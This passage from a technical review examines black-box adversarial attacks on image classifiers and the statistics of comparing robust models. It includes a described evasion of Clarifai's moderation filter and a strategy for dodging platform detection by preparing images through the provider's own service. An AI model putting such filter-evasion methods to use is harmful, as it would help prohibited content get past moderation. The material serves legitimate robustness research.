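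The result is only weak evidence about WRN-50-2, whose training was much lighter. Xie and colleagues trained against 30 PGD steps with a budget of 16 pixel levels, which took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs for the plain ResNet-152. Salman and colleagues used three steps and a budget of 4 levels for the WRN-50-2 that researchers usually attack.

*Adversarial Vision Challenge*, by Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, describes another competition, which encouraged attacks that need few queries, observe only the model's final decision and work against a wide range of defences. A deployed service that returns only a label puts an attacker in much the same position.

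### Clarifai's moderation models

In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2018) attacked two image filters that Clarifai sold to other businesses. One detected "not safe for work" images and the other sorted images for content moderation. Both returned a confidence score for every category.

Like NES, the attack estimates a gradient from pairs of queries, but it divides the input values into random groups of k and moves one group at a time, by a small amount δ. If v is 1 for the values in the group and 0 elsewhere, the estimate for each value in the group is

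$$\frac{g(x+\delta v)-g(x-\delta v)}{2\delta k},$$

where g is the difference between two categories' logits. Clarifai returned probabilities instead of logits, but the difference between the logarithms of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so the attacker loses nothing.

Larger groups need fewer queries but give a coarser gradient. One estimate for a CIFAR-10 image takes 768 queries with groups of eight values. The attacks on Clarifai used about 200 queries per image, enough for at most 100 groups. On a 224 × 224 input, each of those groups would hold at least 1,500 values.

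Bhagoji and colleagues report a success rate of 95.2% (20 of 21 images) against the "not safe for work" model. With so few images, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 99%, and the researchers chose the images themselves. In one example, the moderation model labelled a photograph of a drug and a syringe "drug" with a confidence of 1.0. After 197 queries and changes of up to 16 levels, it labelled the image "safe" with a confidence of 0.67, though a person could still see the drugs.

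Bhagoji and colleagues had no knowledge of Clarifai's training data and don't report whether the company used adversarial training. Their own tests on CIFAR-10 give some idea of how much it could have helped. They attacked versions of ResNet-32, a narrow network, at 8/255. Their success rates count every wrong label, including mistakes on clean images:

| Training | White-box | 61,440 queries | About 8,000 queries |
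|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| On FGSM examples | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Ensemble adversarial | 100.0% | 100.0% | 90.8% |
| On multi-step examples | 57.3% | 54.6% | 42.4% |

Only multi-step adversarial training, which the robust WRN-50-2 had, made much difference. That network classified just 79.1% of clean images correctly. Excluding the images it misclassified without any attack, the attacks' success rates against it are about 46%, 43% and 27%. The query attack with the larger budget nearly matched the white-box attack.

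The Clarifai result looks more like the first three networks' results than the fourth's. It doesn't establish how Clarifai trained its models, because the images, categories and perturbation budgets differed. The company may also have replaced the models since, and nobody outside it can rerun the attack on the 2018 versions.

### What queries cost an attacker

Clarifai's service took roughly a minute to answer the 200 queries for one image. At that speed, the 1,000 queries that RobustBlack allows Square would take five minutes, and the 61,440 in the table would take about five hours. An attacker could spend that much time on one valuable image but not on thousands, and would also have to pay if the service charges per query.

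Failed queries take time and may also get the attacker suspended. An attacker who wants to get a drug photograph past a filter starts with an image that the filter blocks, and each small test change leaves it looking almost the same, so nearly all of the 197 queries in the example must have come back as "drug". A platform that suspends users after a few blocked uploads would stop such an attack long before it succeeded, even if its classifier had no robustness. None of the success rates in RobustBlack account for this risk.

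The attacker may be able to avoid detection by the platform. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that many businesses use the same provider's model. An attacker can open an account with the provider, pose as a customer, prepare the image there and then upload only the finished version to the platform, whose filter labels it "safe". The provider would have to detect the attack, but its honest customers also send many prohibited images, because the service is meant to find them.

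Returning less information also makes attacks harder. When Bhagoji and colleagues rounded an undefended network's probabilities to two decimal places, none of their attacks succeeded on more than 28.0% of images with the same settings. Rounding is a form of gradient masking, so the adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker could make larger test changes or switch to a label-only method. Rounding would also give legitimate users less precise probabilities.

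NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning describes reducing the number of queries as the main difficulty for black-box attackers. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That estimate can't hold in general for adversarially trained networks, since SignFlip had a 3.79% success rate against the robust WRN-50-2 with 1,000 queries.

### NIST's guidance and attacks in the wild

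In November 2026 NIST published a draft successor, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), open for comment until December 18. The draft still lists evasion, NIST's term for fooling a trained model with altered inputs, as a topic, but NIST (2026) describes its focus as attacks on agentic systems, which can take actions as well as give answers.

In the 2025 edition, NIST names adversarial training as one of three kinds of defence that have held up against evasion attacks, along with randomised smoothing and formal verification. It notes that stronger attacks during training produce more resilient models, but that this usually lowers clean accuracy and requires a large amount of computation. It calls designing models that resist evasion without losing accuracy an open problem.

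The same edition collects cases of evasion outside the laboratory, none involving a system described as adversarially trained. Several were demonstrations by security researchers. In one, researchers trained a substitute for Proofpoint's email filter and used what they learned from it to evade the real filter. This is a transfer attack applied to email instead of images.

Criminals have mostly used simpler methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. A New Jersey man later used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, according to prosecutors. All of these changes would exceed a budget of 4/255, so an ℓ∞ success rate can't be used to estimate how often they would work on an adversarially trained network.

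The closest thing to a count of adversarial examples against a deployed system comes from a commercial detector of phishing pages. Researchers went through 4,600 samples that its image classifier had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing perturbations. But the sample would have excluded any page with a perturbation computed well enough to make the classifier confidently wrong.

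## What small differences between models and between attacks show

Papers often rank models and attacks by differences of a point or two. The robust ResNet-50 and WRN-50-2 are a good test of what such a difference means, because Salman and colleagues trained both in the same way and the networks differ only in the width of the middle layer of each block.

### How much width adds

Widening the network raised robust accuracy at 4/255 by 3.18 points, from 34.96% to 38.14%. But Djilani and colleagues found that AutoAttack's success rate fell by less than one point, from 43.84% to 42.87%. Most of the gain in robust accuracy came from clean accuracy, which rose from 64.02% to 68.46%.

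Robust accuracy equals C(1 − S), so the gain splits into two parts:

$$R_W-R_{50}=(C_W-C_{50})(1-S_{50})+C_W(S_{50}-S_W).$$

WRN-50-2's accuracy under attack is 3.18 points higher than ResNet-50's. Its higher clean accuracy accounts for 2.42 points, the gain it would have made if it had lost the same share of its correct answers as ResNet-50. The other 0.76 points come from losing a smaller share. The leaderboard's accuracies imply that the attack succeeded on 44.3% of the images WRN-50-2 had classified correctly, compared with 45.4% for ResNet-50. WRN-50-2 classifies 159 more images correctly under attack, about 121 of them because of its higher clean accuracy.

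This split may slightly understate the wider network's advantage. WRN-50-2 correctly classifies 222 more clean images than ResNet-50, and many of the extra images are probably near a decision boundary, which makes them easier to attack. On the images that both networks classify correctly, WRN-50-2's advantage could be larger than 0.76 points.

### What the ± figures leave out

The Square attack's success rate falls from 16.05% on ResNet-50 to 15.09% on WRN-50-2. It fooled ResNet-50 on about 514 of the 3,201 images the network had classified correctly, and WRN-50-2 on about 517 of 3,423. These counts are nearly equal, so the rate fell because WRN-50-2 classified more images correctly before the attack.

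A different sample of test images would have given slightly different rates. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error of the difference:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{S_1(1-S_1)}{n_1}+\frac{S_2(1-S_2)}{n_2}},$$

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images that each network first classified correctly. Here it is about 0.9 points. (Using all 5,000 images for both networks would give 0.7, but the published rates appear to count only the correctly classified ones.) The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the measured difference, so it runs from 2.7 points in favour of WRN-50-2 to 0.8 points in favour of ResNet-50. The difference could easily be chance. So could the fall in AutoAttack's success rate, which is 0.97 points with a standard error of 1.2.

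Djilani and colleagues report the two Square rates as 16.05 ± 0.21 and 15.09 ± 0.1, where the ± figures are standard deviations over three random seeds. A new seed changes which squares the attack tries but not the test images, so these figures don't measure how much the rates would vary on other images. The gap between the rates could therefore still be due to chance in the choice of images, even though it is much larger than the ± figures. MI-FGSM's rates of 1.68% and 1.34% are both reported with ± 0.00, although they correspond to only about 54 and 46 images.

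The difference between ResNet-18 and the other two networks is much clearer. Square succeeded on 20.58% of the images that ResNet-18 classified correctly, 5.5 points more than on WRN-50-2, and the standard error of that difference is about 1 point. But ResNet-18 is also shallower and uses a different kind of block, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of width.

### Testing on the same images

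The standard error above treats the two networks as if researchers had tested them on separate samples. In fact they faced the same 5,000 images, and an image that is easy to attack on one network is often easy on the other. A paired test uses this information. It takes the images that both networks classify correctly and ignores those on which the attack has the same result for both. Let b be the number of images on which the attack fools only ResNet-50, and c the number on which it fools only WRN-50-2. If the networks are equally vulnerable, b and c should differ only by chance. McNemar's test measures the difference in standard errors as

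$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}},$$

and values beyond about 2 are unlikely to be chance.

Suppose both networks classify the same 3,000 images correctly, and Square fools ResNet-50 on 480 of them and WRN-50-2 on 450. The strength of the evidence depends on how many images are in both groups:

| Fooled on both | Only on ResNet-50 | Only on WRN-50-2 | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 408 | 378 | 1.1 |
| 300 | 180 | 150 | 1.7 |
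| 400 | 80 | 50 | 2.6 |

The first row shows what unrelated results would produce, and it matches the unpaired calculation. In the last row, the same one-point difference is fairly strong evidence of a real difference. Djilani and colleagues report only rates, not results for individual images, so the actual overlap is unknown, but anyone could find it by rerunning their code. Testing on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would also help, because the unpaired standard error would be about 0.3 points, small enough to detect a one-point gap.

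At 4/255, all fourteen black-box attacks in the study had lower success rates on WRN-50-2 than on ResNet-50. This agreement may not be much stronger evidence than a single comparison, because the attacks share the same test images and one group of borderline images can affect them all. At 8/255, eight of the twelve attacks with published results did better against WRN-50-2 than against ResNet-50. At 16/255, all twelve did worse against WRN-50-2. WRN-50-2 is probably slightly harder to fool, by about a point, but these tests can't establish that.

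Even a precise test of the two networks would not settle whether width helps in general, because Salman and colleagues trained only one network of each kind at this budget, and retraining the same architecture from new random weights would change the results somewhat. The CIFAR-10 evidence is better in this respect because three papers each trained their own pair of networks. All three found that doubling the width of a WRN-34-10 raised robust accuracy by 0.7 to 0.8 points. None of these results is convincing alone, since with 10,000 test images an unpaired difference has to reach about 1.4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Their agreement is better evidence, although all three papers used the same test images.

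### White-box rank and black-box rank

When models differ widely in robustness, their white-box rank is a good guide to their black-box rank. Djilani and colleagues attacked nine robust models and found that black-box attacks generally succeeded less often on models where AutoAttack succeeded less often. The seven models with published Square rates fall in the same order under Square and AutoAttack, from ConvNeXt-L as the hardest to fool to ResNet-18 as the easiest.

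That perfect agreement is partly luck. Square's rates on the four strongest of those seven models range only from 8.56% to 8.90%, and the standard error of the difference between any two is about 0.6 points, so their order could easily change with new images. SignFlip's rates on the same four models don't follow the white-box order. Its rate fell from 1.63% on the smaller ConvNeXt to 1.42% on the larger one, but rose from 1.28% on the smaller Swin to 1.65% on the larger one.

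Djilani and colleagues call this levelling-off a plateau and conclude that the best defences now bring diminishing returns against black-box attacks. Their evidence is thin, because the models on the plateau have AutoAttack success rates between 25.48% and 27.14%, so they hardly differ under white-box attack either. A proportionate improvement against black-box attacks would be too small to see. Evidence of diminishing returns would require a model that is much more robust than these under AutoAttack but no better against black-box attacks.

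The transfer rates also have little room left to fall. MI-FGSM succeeds on 0.56% of images for Swin-L and 0.37% for Swin-B, or roughly 22 and 14 images. When every result is this close to zero, the test cannot distinguish good models from better ones, which statisticians call a floor effect.

### The mixed ensemble

The model that combines a robust network with a standard one breaks the pattern. It mixes a ConvNeXtV2-L and a Swin-L by a nonlinear rule, to recover some of the clean accuracy that adversarial training costs. Djilani and colleagues found that it had the lowest AutoAttack success rate of all nine models, yet several black-box attacks did better against it than against WRN-50-2:

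| Attack at 4/255 | WRN-50-2 | Mixed ensemble | Swin-L alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 42.87% | 25.48% | 25.98% |
| MI-FGSM | 1.34% | 2.03% | 0.56% |
| VNI-FGSM | 1.59% | 2.48% | 0.64% |
| TI-FGSM | 2.78% | 1.76% | 1.14% |
| LGV | 2.58% | 2.57% | 1.03% |
| BASES | 2.35% | 4.77% | 1.26% |
| TREMBA | 3.22% | 2.94% | 1.25% |

The difference for BASES is more than five standard errors, so it isn't chance. It also has a large effect on the ranking. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two orders agree completely and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between AutoAttack's success rates and those of BASES is 0.90 for the eight single networks and 0.33 when the ensemble is included.

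The two rankings are compatible because the ensemble has fewer vulnerable images than WRN-50-2, but a larger share of them are easy to attack using standard surrogates. BASES succeeded about a fifth as often as AutoAttack on the ensemble and about a twentieth as often on WRN-50-2.

Djilani and colleagues attribute the ensemble's unusual weakness to its standard member, and their other results support this. BASES used ten standard surrogates, including a small ConvNeXt, which may resemble the ensemble's ConvNeXtV2-L. With robust surrogates, BASES's success rate on the ensemble rose to 11.77%, slightly below the 12.55% on Swin-L alone. This weakness is therefore limited to attacks from standard surrogates.

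WRN-50-2's advantage over the ensemble also disappears at larger budgets. At 16/255, BASES succeeded on 12.07% of images for WRN-50-2 and 10.12% for the ensemble. A possible reason is that the attack already fools the standard member on most of the easy images at that budget, while the robust member still classifies many of the others correctly.

Randomness can make a model look more robust under black-box attack than it is. Dong and colleagues tested a random self-ensemble, which averages a network's predictions over random noise. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the white-box attack BIM left it with 23.5% accuracy, compared with 48.3% for the adversarially trained WRN-34-10. Under the black-box attack NES, the self-ensemble had 79.7% accuracy and the WRN-34-10 had 65.5%. But NAttack, with the same query limit, left both with 48.6%, so the self-ensemble's 14-point lead under NES reflected how poorly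 NES works against noise.

### The Muon study

Papers that propose new training methods often report transfer results as extra evidence of robustness. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changes the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. It uses Muon in place of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the normal choice for adversarial training, which moves the weights down the gradient, usually with momentum. If the matrix of accumulated gradients has the singular value decomposition PΣVᵀ, Muon discards the stretching factors in Σ and updates the weights using PVᵀ, so no single direction dominates.

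Yan and colleagues prove that Muon's updates, combined with weight decay, keep each layer's largest stretching factor below a ceiling. The argument for robustness is that layers that stretch their inputs less also magnify perturbations less. But the ceiling is about 2,200 with their settings, while the factors they measured in three networks ranged from about 1 to 55. They acknowledge that the bound is loose and that SGD often gives smaller factors than Muon, so the case for Muon rests on experiments.

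They trained WRN-34-20 networks on CIFAR-10 with SGD, Muon and AdamW, a third optimiser. For the transfer test, they ran 100 steps of PGD on a standard PreActResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, and submitted the resulting images to each target. These are the accuracies at the end of training, under ℓ∞ attacks, with approximate success rates in the last two columns:

| Optimiser and training norm | Clean | Transfer | White-box | Transfer success | White-box success |
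|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, ℓ∞ | 83.62% | 80.72% | 39.17% | 3.5% | 53.2% |
| AdamW, ℓ∞ | 75.17% | 71.23% | 40.91% | 5.2% | 45.6% |
| Muon, ℓ∞ | 87.44% | 85.10% | 46.76% | 2.7% | 46.5% |
| Muon, ℓ2 | 91.16% | 88.30% | 27.84% | 3.1% | 69.5% |

On the transferred images, the network trained with Muon keeps 85.10% accuracy, 4.4 points more than the one trained with SGD. About 3.7 of those points come from higher clean accuracy, and the images turn only about 3% of either network's correct answers into wrong ones. Yan and colleagues nonetheless take these results as a sign of stronger robustness across models and better resistance to real black-box threats.

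The last row shows how weak the transfer test is. The network trained with an ℓ2 budget has the highest accuracy of the four under transfer attack but the lowest under white-box attack, which can fool it on more than two-thirds of the inputs it otherwise classifies correctly. The transfer test is weak because its surrogate is a standard network, and Mądry and colleagues had already found in 2017 that adversarial examples from a standard network hardly affect a robust one.

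A transfer test can also be uninformative when the surrogate is robust. Dong and colleagues transferred BIM examples from a network trained with TRADES to several others. An undefended ResNet-56 kept 70.3% accuracy and the adversarially trained WRN-34-10 kept 70.2%. Under white-box BIM, they kept 0.0% and 48.3%, respectively. If a defended and an undefended network score about the same on a test, a small difference between two defended networks on that test is little evidence that one is more robust.

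### Tuning and checkpoints

In the Muon study's white-box tests, the WRN-34-20 trained with Muon has a robust accuracy 7.6 points higher than the one trained with SGD at the end of training, and 5.5 points higher (46.58% against 41.12%) using each optimiser's best saved checkpoint. Both gaps are far too large to be explained by chance in the test images. But the SGD baseline is poor. RobustBench lists seven WRN-34-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 without extra data, and the lowest robust accuracy among them is 53.42%. That is 12 points above the SGD network and 7 points above the Muon network.

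A new method can easily beat an old one that is badly tuned. Yan and colleagues give a single initial learning rate, 1.0, for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they found that SGD worked with a rate of 1.0 while Muon and AdamW needed 0.0001. If the best rate can differ ten-thousandfold between optimisers, a comparison at one shared rate may mostly measure which optimiser that rate suits. On 2,000 ImageNet images under ℓ∞ attack, a ResNet-50 trained with SGD kept 22.22% accuracy, and one trained with Muon kept 19.04%. The researchers attribute this gap to tuning and call for more tuning before drawing conclusions about Muon at that scale. The same caution should apply to Muon's wins on CIFAR-10.

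The choice of checkpoint matters too, because networks often lose robust accuracy late in adversarial training (robust overfitting). Yan and colleagues also compared Muon with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which searches for weights where small changes hardly affect the loss. On a WRN-34-10, Muon led by 0.63 points at the best checkpoints (46.71% against 46.08%) but trailed by 2.39 points at the last ones (43.81% against 46.20%).

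Their AutoAttack results for the WRN-34-10 don't settle the matter, because they are identical to the figures they report elsewhere for APGD alone: 46.71% for Muon, 44.11% for SGD and 42.47% for AdamW. AutoAttack adds other attacks to APGD, and those are very unlikely to have broken no further images on any of the three networks, so one set of figures is probably mislabelled.

A small gain can disappear under an adapted attack, even if it was measured with a genuine AutoAttack run. Adding MeanSparse to the robust RaWideResNet-70-16 on RobustBench raised its AutoAttack accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but an attack adapted to MeanSparse cut it to 68.94%. The gain on the leading WRN-94-16 was also reversed. In both cases, AutoAttack overestimated the model's robust accuracy by more than the apparent gain.

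### Attacks that beat earlier ones by a little

Comparisons between attacks on standard networks often have a ceiling effect, because the older attack already succeeds almost every time. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) compares a new query attack with Square on standard ImageNet networks at a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. Square succeeded on 99.6% of images for one network and 99.9% for the other, so a new attack could improve the success rate by at most 0.4 percentage points. The number of queries is more informative. The new attack needed far fewer queries on the hardest 5% of images, but Square needed fewer on average.

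Unequal query budgets can also determine the result of a comparison. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) compares a general-purpose search method with Square on 100 images from each of three datasets. Square succeeded on every image, and the new method made smaller changes. But Square tries one candidate per iteration and the new method tries ten, so equal numbers of iterations would mean ten times as many queries for the new method. The paper acknowledges that the two also have different goals and stopping rules. Square uses the full perturbation budget by design and doesn't try to make smaller changes.

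*Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) tested a method that fixes one wrong class as the target early in an untargeted attack. It included robust models because they leave more room for improvement. The method saved queries on a standard ResNet-50 but gave no significant advantage on the robust ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 of Salman and colleagues. The paper used a paired test on 50 images and corrected for multiple comparisons. Without such a correction, a researcher who makes fourteen independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold has about an even chance of at least one false positive.

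With 50 images, an unpaired comparison would have a standard error of about 10 points and could miss a large improvement. Comparing results image by image is more informative. On the robust ResNet-50, the three versions of the attack failed on 22, 21 and 21 images, which were nearly the same images each time. The paper concludes that adversarial training leaves two groups of images, those on which the attack succeeds within 100 iterations and those on which it never succeeds. This slightly oversimplifies the results, since the attack succeeded on 9 or 10 of the 50 images only after more than 100 iterations. These images make up about a third of the successes, and a better search might still save queries on them.

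Some differences are too small to be significant even in a paired test. On WRN-50-2, the skip gradient method succeeded on about 49 images and MI-FGSM on 46. If the skip gradient method succeeded on every image that MI-FGSM did, plus three more, z would be 1.7, and any further disagreement between the attacks would lower it. An exact version of the test needs at least six images on which the attacks disagree, all favoring the same attack, to reach the 5% level. TI-FGSM's lead over LGV on the same network, 2.78% against 2.58%, is about seven images. It would be significant only if LGV succeeded on hardly any images that TI-FGSM missed.

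### What a convincing gain would look like

To compare two training methods convincingly, researchers would tune each method separately and train several networks with each. They would report both clean and robust accuracy, and test every network on the same images with adapted attacks as well as AutoAttack. They would also test several perturbation budgets, because the ranking can change with the budget. In tests by Dong and colleagues, TRADES beat ordinary adversarial training under white-box attack at a budget of 0.05 but lost to it at 0.15. Tests of black-box resistance should include transfer attacks from robust surrogate models and a query attack such as Square.

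A new attack can improve on earlier ones only if the target model has vulnerable images that they missed. WRN-50-2 is such a model, since AutoAttack succeeds on about 950 more of its images than Square does with 1,000 queries. If a new attack with the same access to scores and the same query limit as Square succeeded on a tenth of those images and kept all of Square's successes, the success rate would rise from 15.09% to about 17.9%. With 95 images gained and none lost, z would be almost 10.
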